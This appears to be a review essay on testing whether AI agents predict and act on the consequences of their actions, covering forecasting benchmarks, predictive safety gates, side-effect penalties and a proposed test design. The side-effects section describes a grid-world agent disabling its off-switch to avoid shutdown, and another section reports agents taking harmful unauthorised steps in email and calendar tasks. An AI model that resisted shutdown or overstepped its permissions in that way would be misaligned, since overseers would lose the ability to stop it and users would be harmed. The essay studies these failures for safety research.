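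Direct forecasts should be more accurate than simulations, for two reasons. First, a simulated effect is the difference between two much larger numbers. If a simulation overstates vaccination by 10 points in the control group and 14 in the treatment group, its estimate of the effect is 4 points too high, an error that may be as large as the effect itself. Second, a direct forecaster can take into account that most interventions achieve little, which a simulated respondent who reads one message and answers one question cannot do. This could explain why GPT-4's simulations predicted effects twice as large as the real ones, while Astra's direct forecasts were close to the right size.

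Among early systems, newer models were clearly better at forecasting. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, had models forecast one large experiment on emotions and gender. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 experts. More recent gains are smaller. On the 21 papers that all six models Vivalt tested had forecast, the mean squared error was 0.030 for GPT-5.1, about 0.023 for the next four models and 0.021 for Astra. Asking Claude Fable 5 the same questions again changed its score on a larger set of papers by 0.003, so the differences among the five best models may be due to chance.

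The studies also differ in the outcomes they cover. Ashokkumar and colleagues mostly predicted how people answer questions after reading a text. Li and Ji's largest errors were for work that people actually did, and the vaccination trials recorded whether people went to a clinic. But many of the trials in Vivalt's sample also took place outside the laboratory, so real behaviour can sometimes be predicted.

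Researchers could settle much of this by giving GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4o mini the same unpublished trials and having each model forecast every effect twice, once directly and once by simulating the participants.

### What most trials leave out

A forecast can predict a trial's result perfectly and still be a poor guide to what the policy would do if it were extended to everyone. Suppose a town has 200 jobseekers and 100 vacancies. A programme trains half of the jobseekers, and 60 of them find work, compared with 40 of the others. The measured effect is 20 percentage points. But there are still only 100 jobs, so 10 of the jobs filled by trained jobseekers would otherwise have gone to the untrained. If the government trained everybody, the number finding work would still be 100.

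Write Y(t, p) for the share of people who find work, where t is 1 for trained people and 0 for untrained people, and p is the share of jobseekers trained. The trial and the national policy then measure different things:

- effect in the trial: Y(1, ½) − Y(0, ½) = 60% − 40% = 20 points
- spillover on the untrained: Y(0, ½) − Y(0, 0) = 40% − 50% = −10 points
- effect of training everybody: Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 50% − 50% = 0

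A test based on the trial would give full marks to a model that predicted 20 points, even if the model failed to account for the jobs running out. If a model did account for this and lowered its forecast to zero, the test would score it as badly wrong.

Trials can also understate a benefit. In the simulated epidemic that vaccination slowed, more than half of the prevented infections were indirect. A trial that compared vaccinated people with their unvaccinated neighbours would miss most of this indirect benefit, because both groups share it. The Swedish and Ghanaian trials measured who got vaccinated but did not count infections.

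Prices cause a similar problem. If a charity gives cash to a few households in a district, it barely affects local shops, but if it gives cash to everyone, prices may rise and reduce what the money buys, or shops may expand and hire more people. Both changes take time, so a trial that ends after a year may miss them.

Researchers can measure some spillovers by varying the share of people treated from place to place. Bruno Crépon and colleagues did this in France in "Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?" (2013) and found that young jobseekers who received job-search help gained partly at the expense of others who did not. Treating whole villages, as in Ghana, also captures neighbours' influence on one another, but not effects on other villages.

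Experiments that measure both a direct effect and a spillover would make good tests of foresight, since a model can be asked to predict both. Vivalt's questions cover different subgroups and follow-up dates, and two of the studies concern real policies, a ban on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. But the main results pool all the questions into one error, so they don't show whether the models predict spillovers, price changes or long-run reactions as well as they predict the effect on the people treated. Labelling each question by type would make this easy to check. Each type would need its own baseline that always predicts zero effect, because indirect effects are often small, and a small effect is easy to forecast to within 0.05 SD.

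In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate experiments in which participants influence one another. Small simulated groups discussed a foreign-policy choice, either as equals or as advisers to a leader who then decided. The treatment effect had the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons, and the direction also matched in all three experiments on individuals.

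This is weak evidence that the model can predict the effects of discussion. In the original experiments, discussion did not significantly reduce individuals' biases, so someone who ignored discussion and predicted the individual results again would also have done well. These biases are also well known, such as people taking more risks when a choice mentions lives lost instead of lives saved.

### Human forecasts of environmental harm

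Ecology has few randomised trials of large projects, but it has a long record of human predictions. Many countries require developers to predict the effects of a mine, dam or port before they build it. An auditor can return years later and compare the prediction with what happened. Ralf Buckley did this for Australia in "Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia" (1991). He put the average accuracy of the important, quantified and testable predictions at 44%. The average was 33% where the harm turned out worse than predicted and 53% where it did not.

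This record could provide a human baseline for AI systems. A researcher could give a model the description of the site and the project without the developer's predictions, then score the model's forecasts and the developer's against the monitoring data. The baseline would be fairly easy to beat, because developers have a reason to play down the harm. Recent projects would make better test cases than those in Buckley's audit, whose outcomes may be in the training data.

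Monitoring shows only what happened after the project began. If fish decline near a new port, the port may not be the cause. The test would therefore work best where the auditor also had data from a similar site without a project. It would also cover direct effects better than indirect ones, because auditors can check only what somebody measured, and monitoring programmes tend to track the effects that the developer predicted.

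### Social events with the names removed

Most events that matter to a government have no control group. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can forecast how such events unfold. It used five real cases, including a conflict between the United States and Iran, the American ruling on TikTok and a series of US tariff increases. For each case, it built a timeline from news reports and social media, stopped it at 25 dates and asked the models what happened next.

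To keep models from recalling the real event, the researchers replaced every name and moved all the dates in a case by the same amount, up to 180 days. Three language models then tried to identify the event, and the researchers released the timeline only if none could do so confidently.

Six models estimated the chance that some events would happen within a given period, and predicted when other events would happen. Always answering 50%, or always choosing the middle of the period, scores about 50 out of 100. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 75.0, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 70.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 66.3. Three agent systems built around a weaker model did no better than that model alone.

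The scoring rule for the probabilities encourages exaggeration because it subtracts the average distance between the forecast and the outcome from 100. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who answers 70% can expect a score of 58, while one who answers 100% can expect 70. The models ranked in the same order under two rules that don't have this problem, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

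Restoring the real names and dates raised the probability scores by only one point on average. The researchers conclude that the models were not relying on memory. The difference would also be small if the models recognised the events without the names and dates, although the results from three models that tried to identify the events make this less likely. Testing the models on events from after their training data ended would remove the doubt.

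The researchers call each altered timeline a "counterfactual social world", but changing the names does not change what anyone does. The questions are about what happens next, not what would have happened if the government had delayed the tariffs. They therefore test association, like the FreeCiv questions in which a model was told that a civilisation had lost cities.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to predicting cause and effect in *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*. Their system predicts how a news event will move prices on betting markets, where a price reflects the probability that traders give to an outcome. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such a prediction is causal only if nothing else drives both the event and the price. That condition is plausible for a scheduled announcement, but much less plausible when officials act because the markets are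 already falling.

### Plans that depend on other people's moves

In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder prediction becomes when other people's actions are unknown. They used records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around Europe. Players write their orders in secret, and all the orders then take effect simultaneously. A model saw the current board and either every player's orders or only one player's, and had to predict the next board.

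| Forecaster | Next board exactly right, all orders known | Next board exactly right, only own orders known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Rule: every known order succeeds and nothing else moves | 51.1% | 7.7% |

The left column tests whether the model knows the rules, and the right one also requires it to anticipate the other players. When the other players' orders were hidden, no model beat the simple rule in the phases when armies move and fight. Asking GPT-6 Sol to also predict the other players' behaviour raised its overall score from 7.5% to 11.9%, so part of the problem was that it had not considered their behaviour carefully.

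Low scores are partly unavoidable here because nobody can reliably guess six sets of secret orders, and one misplaced army makes the whole predicted board wrong. Asking the model to give probabilities for several possible boards would be fairer.

The second data set came from Polymarket, a betting market, where hiding the other traders' orders lowered accuracy less. GPT-6 Sol correctly predicted the direction of the next hour's price change 54.6% of the time with the orders and 48.5% without them. In these cases, one trader often placed a large order, which can move the price by itself. The other traders' orders mattered much more when that trader did nothing.

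Ni and colleagues also tested interventions directly by changing one player's orders and running the game's program to see what would have happened. Sometimes the new orders led to the same board. In these cases, the two Qwen models trained on game records still predicted a difference 52% and 60% of the time when they weren't given the other players' orders, and about 30% of the time when they were. The models thus confused the effect of the player's change with changes in their own guesses about the other players' orders.

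An agent that relies on such predictions will be too optimistic. Ni and colleagues had an agent play ten phases against six computer opponents, either in the real game or in an imagined one where a language model predicted each new board. They then replayed the agent's orders from the imagined game in the real one. The agent succeeded if it ended with at least as many supply centres (the places players fight over) as it started with. When the trained models or GPT-6 Sol predicted the boards, the agent succeeded more often in the imagined game than in the real one. When replayed in the real game, the imagined plans succeeded far less often than plans made there.

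The replay was a hard test because the agent could not change its orders when the real board began to differ from the imagined one. In practice, an agent could adjust its orders after each move, but the harder test is the relevant one for actions that cannot be undone.

A further experiment let the agent adjust at every step. It considered up to ten sets of orders, and a language model predicted the board after each. When the model was given the opponents' orders, the agent did better with more options, and with ten it did almost as well as if it had tested them in the real game. When the model wasn't given the opponents' orders, the predicted gain kept growing with the number of options, but the real gain stayed near zero.

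Any forecaster who makes random errors would show some of this overconfidence. Suppose ten plans are all worth nothing, and forecasts of their value typically miss by one point in either direction. An agent that picks the plan with the highest forecast will expect it to be worth about 1.5 points on average, because it has picked the plan it overestimated most. This overestimate grows as the agent compares more plans. The agent can reduce it by lowering its highest forecasts, or by checking each plan against many possible sets of opposing moves instead of a single guess.

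## Whether agents act on the consequences they predict

An agent may predict a consequence correctly without changing what it does. It may settle on an action before making the prediction, give the predicted harm no weight, or fail to connect the prediction with the choice it is making. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe three cases in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* in which a model moving through a grid chose to walk into an obstacle. When they asked it separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked.

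An agent that records a forecast before each action, as the simulated mayor did in the epidemic study, may have chosen the action first and then written a forecast to justify it. The forecast and action would then agree even if the forecast had no influence. To test for influence, the researcher has to replace the forecast with a false, empty or correct one and keep everything else the same. If the agent makes the same choice each time, the forecast isn't influencing the decision.

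### Naming a problem and responding badly

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models run a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks, 50 times each. Six kinds of hidden problem could arise, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, and the agent had to infer them from noisy weekly reports. It also had to write a reason for every order, which gave the researchers a record of what it had inferred.

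All four models named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually in the week the problems began, but their costs differed greatly. Deb and Krishnan used a scale on which 0 matches a fixed ordering rule that ignores every warning sign, and 1 matches a statistical program that sees the same reports as the agent but also knows the true odds of each problem. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49. Grok 4.5 scored −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.23, so on average both did worse than the fixed rule, even though they had identified most of the problems.

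Deb and Krishnan call this a gap between knowing and doing, but part of it may be a failure to predict. In one run, Sonnet recognised that the port was congested, then refused to order more because 104 units were already on the way. It was counting goods stuck behind the congestion, and it ended with four weeks of empty shelves. Sonnet seems not to have worked out what the congestion meant for its deliveries. The agents gave written reasons that show what they believed about the present, but nobody asked them what they expected each order to do.

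Okcu and colleagues split an agent's loss into the value it gives up by not taking the best action according to its own beliefs and the value it could gain by knowing the true state. When gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, reasoned before acting, the first part fell from 0.47 to 0.27, while the second rose from 0.21 to 0.31. This is weak evidence because the researchers had to infer the model's preferences from its moves, and those inferred preferences predicted only 45% of the new moves it made after reasoning, when guessing would get 25%.

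*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) also suggests that reasoning helps. In tasks that required an outside tool, models sometimes correctly judged that they needed the tool but failed to use it properly. For the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, such cases were 43 percentage points more common than the reverse, but for the reasoning version the difference was only 2 points. However, deciding to use a tool that a model knows it needs is simpler than working out how much to order while a port is blocked.

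### Predictions as a safety check

Giving an agent a simulator can remove the difficulty of predicting consequences. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of their surroundings before acting. The tasks included pushing boxes and crossing a frozen lake. Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose by at most two points for the other two. GPT-5 used the simulator in only 21% of tasks. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of them, and its success fell from 35% to 27%. Forcing agents to simulate first made the results even worse. Agents often simulated repeatedly without making progress, so a simulator can distract them.

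These were models from 2024 and 2025. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on office work with permissions and privacy rules, and on household tasks with physical hazards. Each agent worked under three conditions: with no outside predictions, with the option to request a prediction of an action's consequences, which it could ignore, and with a gate that checked its actions and sent back those with a risky prediction for revision. The same model normally made the predictions and the decisions.

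The table shows the results for office work, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety: no predictions | Safety: optional | Safety: binding | Completion: no predictions | Completion: optional | Completion: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
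| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Binding predictions made all four models safer here but used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). Optional predictions helped two models and hurt the other two. In the household tasks, binding predictions raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33%, but for the other three models it fell by 1 to 7 percentage points.

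Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6 Terra never requested a prediction in the household tasks, yet it completed 22% of them safely when predictions were available and 27.5% when they weren't. Unless the availability of predictions made it act less safely, chance can shift these figures by more than five points.

When agents in the office tasks asked for predictions, they changed their next action 88% to 95% of the time. But the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0% to 20%.

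Zhao and colleagues also tested predictions directly by giving seven models recorded runs and having them predict whether the current action, or one up to five steps later, would break a safety rule. Several models detected a much smaller share of the violations at later steps, even where their overall accuracy did not fall much. Accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that labels every action "safe" is 95% accurate but detects none of the risky ones.

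The decline over longer horizons doesn't show that the models are bad at predicting delayed effects, because each later answer depends on what the agent did at that step. A model could correctly predict everything the current action will cause and still miss a violation because it didn't predict that the agent would later publish a private file.

### Altering what the agent reads

To see whether decisions followed the content of the predictions, Zhao and colleagues altered it. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B on office work, with the gate in place in every row but the first:

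| What the agent read | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Predictions with risky and safe reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| True result of the action, from a test copy of the system | 84.7 | 78.3 |

They conclude that agents can become safer without faithfully using the content of the predictions. The table supports this only in part, because the gate acts on the verdict whether or not the agent understands it. Replacing the explanation with unrelated text left the verdict in place, so the gate could still block risky actions. Completion fell by 10 points, which suggests that the agent had been using the explanations to find a safe way to finish the job. When the verdicts were reversed, the gate blocked safe actions, so the agent got almost nothing done and had little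 opportunity to break a rule. A cleaner test would alter the optional predictions, which can affect the outcome only if the agent uses them.

In the last row, the agent knew the true result of each action but was no safer than when it predicted the result, perhaps because the test copy showed only the next step and some violations depended on later steps.

### Predicting an outcome or recalling a fact

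Some agents imagine the result of each possible action and pick the action that looks best. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tests what this imagining contributes, using ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent finds household objects and heats, cleans or moves them. The agent reads a short note about each possible action and then rates the action from 1 to 9. The researchers kept the rating step the same and changed only the notes.

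Some notes gave the agent's own simulation, a simulation of a different action, or what the game would actually show next. Others recalled what the agent had last seen in the place concerned. A placebo note contained neutral text as long as the agent's own simulation. The results for Qwen3.8-27B cover 1,590 single decisions, each with four options, and 134 complete games.

| Note | Best action chosen | Games won |
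|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| Placebo text | 85.2% | not tested |
| Recalled observation | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Agent's own simulation | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| Simulation of another action | 78.2% | 76.1% |
| True next observation | 93.8% | 88.8% |

The agent evidently reads the notes, since true notes improved its single decisions and mismatched notes made them worse. Its own simulations did not improve those decisions, but over complete games they helped as much as true notes did, even though they were often wrong. When the agent went to a new place because it had imagined the target object there, it found the object only 32% of the time. Notes that repeated earlier observations produced two-thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that simulating mostly reminds an agent of what it already knows when it has to choose, which in a long game can stop it from searching the same shelf twice.

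The agent's own simulations did not improve single decisions in any of the three models tested. An improvement would have counted against this reading, as would a clear advantage for simulations over recalled observations in complete games. Qwen won four more games out of 134 with simulations than with recalled observations, which could be chance. Gemma-4-31B won eight more games with simulations than with no note, but only two more with recalled observations than with no note. This fits the reading less well, though the numbers are small.

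The reading would also be weaker if the agent won the games in which it imagined the contents correctly. A success rate of 32% is twice the rate on first visits without simulation, so some of what the agent imagined was useful prediction. Chen and Chen treat this as a belief that the agent already held, but any prediction made without new evidence comes from existing knowledge. Someone who knows how strongly cats, rats and birds affect one another still has to do the arithmetic to learn that removing the cats will harm the birds. ALFWorld hardly tests this kind of reasoning, because an agent cannot deduce what is in an unopened drawer. Simulation may do more than remind an agent of what it knows when the outcome follows from known rules in several steps.

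### Penalising side effects

An older line of research measures harmful side effects without testing whether the agent foresaw them. A side effect is a change that the agent causes but its task did not ask for. In one small grid world, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out. The agent's reward doesn't depend on what happens to the box, but the researchers keep a separate score that does.

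Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, discourage such damage by deducting points when an action makes other states of the world harder to reach. Pushing the box into the corner puts every state with the box elsewhere out of reach, so the agent takes the longer route. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, extend the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. Their agent maximises an adjusted reward:

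R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [ Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| ] / [ Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅) ]

R is the task's own reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i is the most the agent could go on to achieve if it pursued another goal i, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a fishing agent earns 1 point for trawling and 0.8 for using lines. The other goals are a large cod catch next year and an intact seabed, and after doing nothing the agent could still score 10 on each. After trawling it could score 9 and 4, and after using lines 9 and 10. With λ = 1, the adjusted rewards are:

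- trawling: 1 − (1 + 6)/20 = 0.65
- lines: 0.8 − (1 + 0)/20 = 0.75

The agent chooses lines, although protecting the seabed isn't part of its task. The designer doesn't have to think of the right goals, since five randomly generated goals were enough in the box world. Turner and colleagues' full version, which looks several steps ahead, behaved as intended in all five of their grid worlds, while relative reachability did so in three.

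The penalty can fail to deter an action that the agent could also take later. In one of the worlds, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. Disabling the switch at the first step changes everything the agent can do later, but an agent that does nothing at that step can still disable it at the next. A version of the penalty that compared only the next step therefore came to 1 point, and the agent disabled the switch. With the researchers' settings, a comparison with being shut down would have produced a penalty of 250 points.

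### What would have happened anyway

A penalty on change needs a baseline to measure change against, and every simple baseline creates a bad incentive in some environments. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In an environment with a sushi conveyor belt, Krakovna and colleagues' agent took a dish off the belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another environment, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then put the vase back to break because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

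Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, but it can discourage repairs in a coupled system. Suppose an agent has removed the cats from the invented island and the rats are multiplying. In the last year when trapping rats can still save the birds, the goal of having many birds has a value of 4 if the agent does nothing and 9 if it traps. The baseline of doing nothing includes the coming loss of birds, so the agent receives a penalty for a change of 5 if it traps, the same penalty as for harming the birds by that amount. Unless the task rewards saving birds, the agent does better by leaving the rats alone.

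Penalising only losses would remove the penalty for helping the birds, but the agent would still be penalised for trapping, because trapping makes any goal that involves rats harder to achieve. The agent would also go unpenalised for the abilities it gains, compared with the baseline, by avoiding being switched off. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown.

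A penalty calculated over a longer period would count the harm to the birds against the agent when it removed the cats. But this works only if the agent's world model predicts that the rats will multiply, so the penalty cannot replace foresight. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point and tests whether language models can write such world models. For nine simple games, 134 of the 135 generated world models ran correctly, but only 28 had exactly the intended structure, and average agreement was 0.37 out of 1. Some mismatches may be harmless differences in detail.

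*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight λ while the agent works, in order to control the long-run rate of bad outcomes. The adjustment would presumably come too late for harms that take years to appear.

Researchers can also measure side effects without relying on the agent's model, which captures damage whether or not anyone foresaw it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced an environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so one disturbance can spread across the board. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes that earlier grid worlds had one immediate side effect per level, whereas SafeLife has many that unfold over time. According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), the test counts delayed effects by letting the world run on after the agent has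 finished and averaging its state over a series of steps. An agent that hardly moved would cause little damage, so SafeLife scores performance on the task separately.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies separate scoring to language-model agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs, the agent took a harmful, unauthorised step, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the trap was an ambiguous request and averaged 8.4% across the other kinds of trap, which include cascading harm. Misreading the request was therefore a bigger problem than failing to foresee a chain of effects.

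### Steps that remove later options

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether agents notice that a harmless-looking step will prevent a later one. The agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Under one rule, whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading about an event can make it impossible to change.

In one story, a dance needs a dragon head that the troupe leaves behind 70% of the time. The agent can go back and load the head onto the van, and it must read a notice to learn which gate the dancers should use. It can also look at a photo taken after the van left. If it ignores the photo, it succeeds every time. If it looks, it has a 70% chance of seeing the head still in the hall, in which case it can no longer load it, so its chance of success falls to 30%.

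The table covers 30 worlds with a trap of this kind. The best possible policy succeeded in 91% of runs when reading locked events.

| Model | Read the trap when reading was harmless | Read the trap when reading locked events | Success when reading locked events |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 67% |
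| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 72% | 45% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule. After reading a trap that blocked the change they needed, they almost always gave up on that change or tried it while admitting it would fail. In one world, Haiku worked out that it had a 60% chance of success if it travelled immediately, and that a bad photo would make the task fail. It read the photo anyway, without calculating that this would cut its chance to 30%.

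When the rule was followed by a reminder that reading can make some changes impossible, these three models made a third to a half fewer mistakes. When the same reminder appeared beside every record, they read the trap in only 1% to 6% of runs. The reminder didn't identify the trap, and the models still read the records they needed at least 95% of the time, so they must have worked out which record to avoid. They could foresee the consequence but often didn't unless prompted. The rule is artificial, but real observations can also rule out later actions, as when a laboratory test uses up the only sample.

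### A combined test

A tester could combine these methods in a simulated lake with two invented species, a predator and its prey. The agent chooses whether to leave the fishing rules alone, ban catching the predator, or combine the ban with a lower limit on the prey. The best option varies from case to case. The instructions state how to weigh the two stocks and the catch, so that a bad choice doesn't merely reflect different priorities. Each case has four steps:

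1. The tester runs every option many times from the same starting point and saves the average results after one year and after ten.
2. The agent forecasts both stocks under every option at both dates.
3. The agent chooses one option and cannot change it later.
4. The simulator carries out the choice, continues after the agent's task has ended, and records any damage to species that the instructions didn't mention.

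Separate copies of the agent get the same cases but different information. The scores below, which are invented, are the share of cases in which each copy chose the best option.

| Copy | What it reads before choosing | Best option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The case alone, with no forecasting step | 65% |
| Placebo | The case, with its main facts repeated | 69% |
| Forecaster | Its own forecasts | 70% |
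| Misled | Its own forecasts, with the options swapped | 35% |
| Informed | The true results from the simulator | 90% |

The informed copy knows the consequences but still chooses wrongly in 10% of cases, so those errors come from how it uses them. The forecaster scores 20 points lower because it has to predict the consequences itself. Forecasting seems to raise the score by 5 points, but repeating the facts raises it by 4, so at most one point comes from working out the consequences. The misled copy's low score shows that the forecasts influence the choice. If it had scored 70%, as the forecaster did, that would have meant the agent was ignoring its forecasts.

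The tester should also check how often the forecaster chose the option that its own forecasts favoured, and how a fixed rule such as "always ban" would have scored. In some cases, one option should rule out a later repair, and half of the copies should include a reminder of this. The test needs many cases. With 200 cases, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, so distinguishing the forecaster from the placebo in this example could take many thousands.
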